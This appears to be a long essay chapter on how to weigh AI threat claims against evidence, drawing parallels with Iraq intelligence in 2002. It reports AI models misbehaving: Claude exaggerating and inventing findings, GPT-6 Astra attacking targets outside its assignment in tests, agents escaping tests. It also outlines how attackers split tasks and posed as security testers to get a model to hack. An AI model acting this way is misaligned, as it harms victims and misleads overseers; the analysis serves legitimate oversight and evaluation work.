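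The claims in Clarke and Knake's book that outsiders could check held up poorly. Clarke and Knake suggested that a computer worm had helped cause the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, but American and Canadian investigators had found that malicious software played no part. They also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that separate investigations traced to soot and dust on power line insulators.

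Outsiders could not check their most alarming claim, that countries such as China had hidden "logic bombs", programs that an attacker can set off later, in the American power grid. A front-page *Wall Street Journal* article had made a similar claim in 2009 on the word of unnamed intelligence officials. Senator Susan Collins then cited press reports of the claim to support a cybersecurity bill, much as Cheney had cited the *New York Times* on the aluminium tubes.

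Brito and Watkins accepted that cyberattacks were a real problem but wanted evidence that the public could examine. Their model was Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because independent researchers had been able to take its code apart. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* replied that a threat can be real despite excessive secrecy, and that someone whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day probably lives in a bad neighbourhood.

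### What later evidence showed

In February 2024, American agencies confirmed part of what Brito and Watkins had called speculation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several partners. The advisory reports that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of multiple organisations that supply energy, water, transport and communications. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. In one case it had already reached a control system.

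The Volt Typhoon intrusions do not show that the claims of 2009 and 2010 were true. The agencies had seen signs of access going back at least five years, to about 2019. The group relied on stolen passwords and the networks' own tools and rarely left programs behind, which does not match the description of a grid full of logic bombs. Kristina Walter, an NSA official, later said "they really failed" in their plan to stay hidden, according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. No cyberattack on the United States has come close to the fifteen-minute catastrophe.

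Brito and Watkins's demand for checkable evidence has therefore held up better than their suspicion that little lay behind the secrecy. An outsider in 2011 could not have told a well-founded warning from an inflated one, because both rested on anonymous officials. The 2024 advisory also shows that the government could publish more than it had. It came with a downloadable list of technical traces left by the hackers that any company could search for on its own network.

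Alarming language has persisted despite these lessons. In November 2024 a British minister, Pat McFadden, warned that Russia could "turn off the lights for millions". Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) reports that many critics thought such talk would spread fear and overshadow more immediate risks. Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* notes that before the 2003 invasion, Iraq itself appeared on lists of states able to wage cyberwar.

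### Who holds the evidence about AI

Most of the evidence about dangerous AI belongs to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Until a company releases a model or gives someone else access to it, only its own staff can test it. The company also decides which results to publish. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says most people "must trust those building them."

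Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and details of how the model works could help competitors. The White House also had good reasons to protect its sources in 2002, but it used the same secrecy to hide disagreements whose disclosure would have endangered nobody.

Outsiders can check claims about what a model can do more easily than claims about what someone has done with it. An outsider who obtains the model can repeat a test, whereas nobody outside German intelligence could question Curveball before the war. But if a company reports that hackers misused its model, the evidence is in its own records and those of the victims, so outsiders are in much the same position as readers of an intelligence report.

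### Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published a claim that rests on evidence outsiders cannot check. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and a handful of the attacks succeeded.

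The hackers built a system that split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic described this as probably the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

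The best-known figure in Anthropic's account is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the pattern and speed of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. It also gave an example in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

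The 80 to 90 percent figure depends on what counts as work, and it seems to leave out building the system that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that people had to build that system and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That is a large saving of labour, but a more modest claim than an attack without human intervention.

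Outside analysts could verify very little of Anthropic's report. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, which other defenders use to look for the same attack. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually include such indicators. According to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could do nothing with the report. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had actually sped up or how often people had to step in.

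Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology firms, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. Those recipients could check part of the story, but the public will not learn what they find unless the recipients publish it. Klein also said he could not reveal all the evidence for blaming China.

The campaign Anthropic reported probably happened. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and the affected organisations, any of which could have contradicted an invented story. Researchers at New York University had also built a similar system that automated much of a ransomware attack, so the method was plausible. How autonomously the AI acted is much less certain, because that claim rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own logs.

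Anthropic's summary states that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that did not work. The CIA would probably have left such an awkward fact out of its public paper on Iraq. But Anthropic also wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across frontier models, right after admitting that it could see only how people used Claude.

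CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the number of targets. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was more careful. In its letter inviting Anthropic to testify, it attributed the account to the company and referred to intrusion "attempts". The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's own phrase. Still, the committee had no source for the attack other than Anthropic. The record of the December hearing, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists four witnesses, all from companies.

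By contrast, outsiders had better reason to believe reports of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to about a dozen large technology, security and financial companies, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. It described only a few, because software makers had not yet fixed most of the others.

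For some of the undisclosed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the code, and nobody can work out the document from the code. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the same report in April. This is a sensible answer to the problem of secret evidence, because it stops a company from inventing proof afterwards. But a hash does not show whether a flaw is serious, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws are trivial until the reports come out.

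The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, checked more directly by having Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI also cautioned that its simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, with no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

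People then used this result to support more than it showed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus called it absurd to claim that the whole internet was vulnerable, according to udn's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Chinese-language summary of a *Guardian* article. To support him, the summary cites AISI's finding that Mythos could break into *only* small, weakly defended systems on its own.

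The word "only" is a mistake. AISI tested the model on an easy target and found that it sometimes succeeded, which shows the least the model can do and leaves open whether it could beat a strong defence. Marcus has better grounds for doubting Amodei's forecast, because breaking into one small network is much less than controlling much of the internet, and AISI's test is not evidence that a model could do that. The test does confirm that Anthropic had not invented the model's hacking ability.

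### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra is harder to check. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its internal risk scale. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating. In the 2025 version of the scale, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

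OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These precautions make sense if the rating is right, but they also prevent most researchers from checking it.

AISI could test more than most researchers because it had a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks, which nobody had asked for, corrupted software that the eventual victim relies on.

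This finding is valuable, and it was unwelcome to OpenAI, which suggests that AISI could publish bad news about a company that had lent it a model. But it mainly concerns whether Astra stays within its instructions, while the Critical rating concerns whether the model can defeat well-protected systems. A simulated attack that goes out of bounds does not settle that, so the public still has to rely mostly on OpenAI's word for the rating.

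The restriction on OpenAI's product does not by itself prove that the company's rating was sincere or accurate. A false rating that restricted the product would be an odd way to attract customers, but it might make the company look more advanced.

### What the intelligence agencies publish about AI

Published intelligence assessments are much less alarming than the companies' warnings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced its latest assessment on 18 March in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The assessment lists AI and quantum computing as critical emerging technologies, according to Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026).

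In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein compared the document with AI companies' claims. He found three passages that treat AI itself as a danger. The strongest calls it essential to "make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". None mentions human extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Klippenstein concluded that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, and he thought this was the most reasonable account available.

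He supported this with two other documents. One, from the Department of Homeland Security, listed problems such as disinformation, cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. The other, a report for the department by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Pentagon, described AI as "adding entropy and chaos" to existing problems.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme of the same threat assessment, citing its use in combat and its economic importance. This differs from Klippenstein's reading but is compatible with it, because Klippenstein was counting warnings about AI itself, while Defense One included rival countries' use of AI.

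Klippenstein makes too much of the agencies' silence. The assessment came out in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and long before Astra, and the Homeland Security document dates from September 2024. American intelligence agencies also mainly watch foreign states and groups, so they would not usually assess a flaw in a California company's unreleased model. Most importantly, the public sees only an unclassified version of the assessment. An article in The National Interest (2026) criticized that version for hedging on specific cyber operations that adversaries were already carrying out.

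The published assessment neither confirms nor contradicts the companies. In 2002, by contrast, the government published a more alarming text on Iraq than its analysts had written in secret, and officials themselves made the case for urgent action. With AI, companies make most of the alarming claims, and the government's public document does not repeat them. An agency that had tested Mythos or Astra and disagreed with the developer would be a better check than one that says little, but only if it published its disagreement.

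### What makes a check independent

An outside check is most useful when the evaluator has a right to see the evidence, can choose its own tests, and can publish the results without the developer's approval. UN inspectors in Iraq had all three powers by early 2003, and their public reports were the best evidence available to anyone outside government.

| Evaluator | Access | Choice of tests | Publication |
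|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors in Iraq, 2002–2003 | Almost any site, under a Security Council resolution | Their own | Public reports to the Security Council |
| AISI, on Mythos Preview and Astra | With the developer's cooperation | Its own simulated attacks | Published findings, including unwelcome ones |
| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | By law, including source code if necessary | Its own, or those of experts it appoints | Must protect trade secrets |

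An evaluator that can use only the released version of a model may learn how well the filters work but nothing about the model behind them. AISI's Astra result, for example, depended on having the filters switched off. A developer that can withdraw access without the filters has some power over an evaluator that wants to test its next model, even if the developer never threatens to do so.

In the essay that contained his warning about botnets, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company but come from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see how a company trains its models and uses them before release, which they could not learn by testing a finished model. They could also become dependent on the company's goodwill,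 or have to sign agreements that keep their most important findings secret. Whether embedding improves on AISI's arrangement therefore depends on who can remove the evaluators and who approves their reports. At the start of October 2026, both pledges were less than a month old, so it was too early to judge them by results.

On 29 September six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, Trump described it as a way for the firms to "self-police". Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and auditors who find a problem may be able to report it only to the company.

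Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that refuse. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to those of the UN inspectors than anything the companies have offered, but by early October the Commission had held them for only about two months.

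American states rely more on disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and state how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

To protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, California lets AI companies black out passages of the documents they must publish. The companies have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The CIA's public paper of October 2002, by contrast, left out the Air Force's dissent on Iraq's drones with no notice of the omission.

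## Whose authority carries AI threat claims, and who checks them?

Most people will never test a frontier model or see a company's internal records, so when they hear that AI might kill everyone, they mostly have to judge the person saying it. In 2002 the claims about Iraq carried the US president's authority. The best-known warnings about AI come from scientists and from staff of the companies that build it, and some politicians treat that as a reason to believe them. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing the technology were clear, politicians should be too (Dima 2026, *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*).

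### What the insiders said

Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human aims, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, though he called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

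There is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said the same of many researchers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10 percent, a figure he found absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade recruited through its own contacts and admits that the group is not representative.

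Scientists outside the companies have also given warnings. In March Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

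Coxon and Hubinger have the kind of authority that Kenneth Pollack had in 2002 as a former CIA analyst, because they have seen things the public has not. They know what unreleased models can do and how well the companies control them. But a forecast of extinction concerns systems that nobody has built yet and how governments and companies will respond to them, which insiders have not seen either.

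### How far the experts disagree

Scholars who opposed the Iraq war had to buy a newspaper advertisement in 2002, whereas news outlets now quote experts who doubt the warnings about AI. When Dario Amodei warned that bots might take over the internet within a year, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, replied that the internet is too varied for one botnet to survive in every part of it, and that traffic tends to route around damage. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Guardian* article that the Taiwanese news site udn also summarised, gives his argument. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday scenarios were "sci-fi".

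Well-known figures disagree widely about the chance of doom from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The list comes partly from Wikipedia and a campaign group, and the people on it do not all mean the same thing by doom.

Surveys are a better guide to a whole field, because reporters and campaigners tend to pick people with striking views. For the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. It collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three rounds of questions to 272 experts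 in late 2025. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them, according to one of its members in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

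| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,489 answers | Chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 10 percent, mean 18 percent |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Chance that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10 percent for 18 of the risks |
| University College London | Main worry about AI, in the researcher's own words | 3 percent named a threat to humanity's existence |
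| Cybernews | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30 percent very plausible, 33 percent somewhat, 8 percent not at all |

The questions differ so much that the answers hardly conflict. In the 272-expert study, a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. An article that reported "experts see a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could therefore be referring to losses smaller than Katrina's or to human extinction.

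In AI Impacts' previous poll, in 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined an invitation to that poll because he thought the questions assumed the "AI-doomer" point of view. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method.

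The newer survey's low response rate is a serious problem. Only 10 percent of those invited replied. About half of those who answered the question on extinction, or roughly 760 of the nearly 20,000 people invited, gave it at least a 10 percent chance. If people like Dietterich didn't reply, the survey overstates how worried the field is. It could also understate the worry, because the leading companies now publish less at these venues and their staff are probably underrepresented.

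A person can think extinction possible and still name something nearer first, so the London team's 3 percent doesn't show that researchers dismiss the danger, although the subtitle of Karanam's article suggests it does. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents found AI spreading false information substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They also split almost evenly on which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 percent choosing faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the present one.

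### When is it reasonable to defer to an expert?

A layperson who can't follow a technical argument can still ask whether the speaker has been right before, whether people with different interests agree, and whether the speaker gives reasons others can examine.

AI has mostly advanced faster than experts expected. In 2016 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task, at lower cost, by 2061. By late 2024 they had moved the date to 2042. But when asked a similar-sounding question about the full automation of all occupations, the same researchers said 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap, and it is hard to defer to a forecast that changes so much with the wording.

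The Forecasting Research Institute takes a stricter approach, collecting predictions specific enough to score later from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). According to Portfolio, the median expert on its panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, and the public expected less than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. Hinton has said that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, which sounds closer to the companies' view than to the panel's. Nobody can yet score the panel's forecasts for 2030 and later, so we can't tell from them which group is right.

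None of these records provides much evidence about extinction, because someone could predict every advance in AI correctly and still have no record of predicting what a superintelligent system would do.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who gain from different outcomes. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, including staff of the competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Outside the industry, a majority of the national security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe already met or exceeded what they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, supported that survey, so it is less independent than it first appears.

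The claims these groups agree on are modest. The letter warns that the world "may need the option to buy time", and 72 percent of respondents in the AI Impacts survey wanted more research on safety. People can hold both views without believing that extinction has a 10 percent chance. Going from those views to that estimate is a leap similar to the one the CIA made over the aluminium tubes, when it judged likely a use that every agency thought possible.

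Reasons that others can examine are the best ground for deferring to an authority, because experts in related fields can object to them. Woodward's point about botnets is one such reason. Researchers at RAND gave another when they concluded that safeguards in nuclear control systems at present prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, and that this might change if governments brought AI into launch decisions. Some people who warn of extinction also give reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argues that the goals engineers train into a system may not last once it can rewrite itself. A reader who doubts this can see which step to dispute. Coxon, by contrast, has conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

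By these standards, a layperson can reasonably accept that many researchers are sincerely worried and that AI agents have already broken out of tests. The percentages deserve much less deference because, as the industry newsletter Big Technology points out, putting a number on a guess makes it look calculated.

### Whom reporters quote

The indexing theory holds that journalists match the range of views in their stories to the range among powerful officials. If so, coverage of AI should include a wider range of views than coverage of Iraq did, because American politicians disagree openly about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while Vice President JD Vance distrusts the companies that ask for regulation, so a reporter can quote a powerful person on either side.

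The *Guardian* article published experts' replies to six striking statements about AI. udn relays five of the six, made by Amodei, Hubinger, Elon Musk, a former British defence secretary and the US treasury secretary. Many of those who replied were sceptics, but none of the university critics chose the subject. Critics of the Iraq war also had to respond to officials' claims rather than choose the subject themselves.

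Some coverage leaves out the disagreement. The International Business Times presented five leading experts, all of whom thought superintelligence could kill everyone. Other articles strengthen the claims they report. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the odds of extinction "this decade", but the article itself reports that Hubinger said within the next decade. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* opens by saying that researchers had "begged" the government to slow AI down. The passage it quotes from *Pacing the Frontier* says only that the world may need to be able to slow down and lacks the tools to do it.

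Writers can also make a source seem more or less authoritative without getting a fact wrong. The International Business Times wrote that Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Both can be true, since the three years include his time at OpenAI.

Bode's larger complaint is that the press is obsessed with doomsday and neglects a worse problem, which is that American regulators no longer work. A few overheated articles can't establish that the press behaves this way. That would take a count of every story over several months, like the one Hayes and Guardino made for Iraq, recording who speaks and whether the subject is extinction or a harm that has already happened. Some reporters are skeptical. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions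 answered*, a reporter writes that a number of the industry's warnings seem to rest on a few incidents with "cherrypicked details".

Indexing theory also gives a reason to expect this breadth to be fragile. If the two American parties settled on one view of AI, whether alarmed or relaxed, reporters would probably quote fewer people who disagreed with it, even if experts remained as divided as they are now.

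### What Congress heard in September

On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named three speakers, none of them a prominent sceptic: Hinton; the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face.

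When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

Hinton repeated his warning in public, so his closed session with senators hid much less than closed sessions did in October 2002. But the public does not know what the senators asked, or whether anyone pressed him on where the year came from. Senator Levin's closed-session question about Saddam helped the public only because Senator Graham got the answer published. Bengio's evidence to the Canadian parliament is on the public record, so other experts can dispute it. Open hearings are a weaker check if companies supply all the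 witnesses, as they did at the House hearing on Anthropic's espionage report.

Members of Congress could check much of what Hinton told them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, have published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and a senator's staff could read them in a day. OpenAI invited both groups in, so senators could ask Cotra what the groups had asked to see but were not shown. To check whether AI is designing better AI, a committee can demand the companies' records. Nobody can test the one-year deadline in advance, but a senator could ask Hinton what he expects to happen by the following September.

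Legislators could also ask AI companies to demonstrate a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, according to Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. A company could show how it shuts down a large group of agents today. That would not prove it could stop a more capable system, but a failure would be informative.

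Voters have given Congress some reason to act. In one American poll, 68 percent supported a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Support for a pause was lower, at 45 to 51 percent, in a six-country poll for *Politico*, so the question's wording probably matters here too. Sanders sensed growing urgency among his colleagues, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. But the House left for the midterm elections and legislation in the Senate stalled. Approaching elections hurried Congress into a vote on Iraq in 2002, but so far they have delayed action on AI.

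### Who profits from alarm, and who profits from calm?

Critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Some allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Musk called the wave of warnings a psychological operation, on the theory that large companies want rules too expensive for start-ups to follow. He runs a competing AI company and had himself joined the calls for a slowdown around the same time. Vance found it a little strange that so many companies were begging for regulation, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.

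Another version is that talk of extinction distracts politicians from harms that AI already causes. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He starts from a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies have found a better method, exaggerating remote dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small.

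His evidence is mostly timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. By September von der Leyen was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules. This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had alarmed many people at once. The Act also allows the Commission to inspect and fine the developers of the most capable models, so if the warnings were meant as a distraction, they worked poorly.

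Lennard (2026) argues more carefully in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives' warnings are convenient for them whatever they believe, because the warnings came as Americans were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also mentions that AI shares had fallen during that round of warnings.

The falling shares support the main reply to the charge. Bengio doubts that there is an elaborate lobbying plan, because slowing down is against the interests of companies that are about to go public at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars. Big Technology says that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure", because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow.

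Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different measures. A rule requiring audits that cost $10 million a year would take a third of the revenue of a start-up with $30 million in revenue, but only 0.05% for a company with $20 billion. A pause in frontier development, by contrast, would hurt the leading companies most. The charge of capture is therefore strongest when a large company asks for costly rules that apply to everyone, and weakest when it accepts rules that apply only to firms like itself, as California's do.

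The reply also doesn't distinguish companies from their employees. Big Technology notes that people who speak out can expect podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Guerrero-Saade thinks the scenarios help laboratories recruit. Mary Phuong, a DeepMind employee whom Palisade interviewed, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. The claim about executives rests on his word, but if it is true, they are doing the opposite of what the government did with its public paper on Iraq.

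People who play down the danger also have interests. Tobacco companies profited from minimising risk, and Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry always did the same. Early in 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Calm about AI risk would benefit anyone waiting to sell AI shares and any company whose products depend on training larger models.

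Fear can also serve those who oppose a slowdown. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that if China gets far ahead in AI, nothing else will matter. That is also a worst-case claim, but it supports going faster. Amodei also calls a Chinese lead a serious danger, and a former Hugging Face engineer suspects that he wants to slow frontier AI development to hold back cheap Chinese models.

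A speaker's motive affects how much weight a warning deserves, but it does not make the warning false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and hears a warning from someone who would give it 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such cases, the listener would hear 8 true warnings and 18 false ones, so the chance of danger rises to about 31 percent. If the speaker stands to profit and would give the warning 80 percent of the time either way, the chance stays at 10 percent rather than falling, and the listener needs other evidence.

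The same is true of reassurance. Hussein Kamel had a motive for playing down Iraq's weapons, but he was right that they were gone.

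## Can worst-case claims about AI be tested?

Officials who warned about Iraq could treat every empty search as a sign of good concealment, so the inspections never weakened their worst case. Some warnings about AI are open to the same criticism, but others are factual claims that can be checked. Researchers can already test whether AI helps a beginner with laboratory work. Dario Amodei's warning about a botnet includes a date, so people will be able to judge it by September 2027. An estimated 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is much harder to check, because humanity will probably survive the decade whether the estimate is about right or far too high.

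### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

A common worst-case claim is that AI will help people with little training make a biological weapon. Models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skills that those tests do not measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, in which chance decided who could use AI (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

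The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease. About half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

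Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. More of the AI users succeeded at growing human cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

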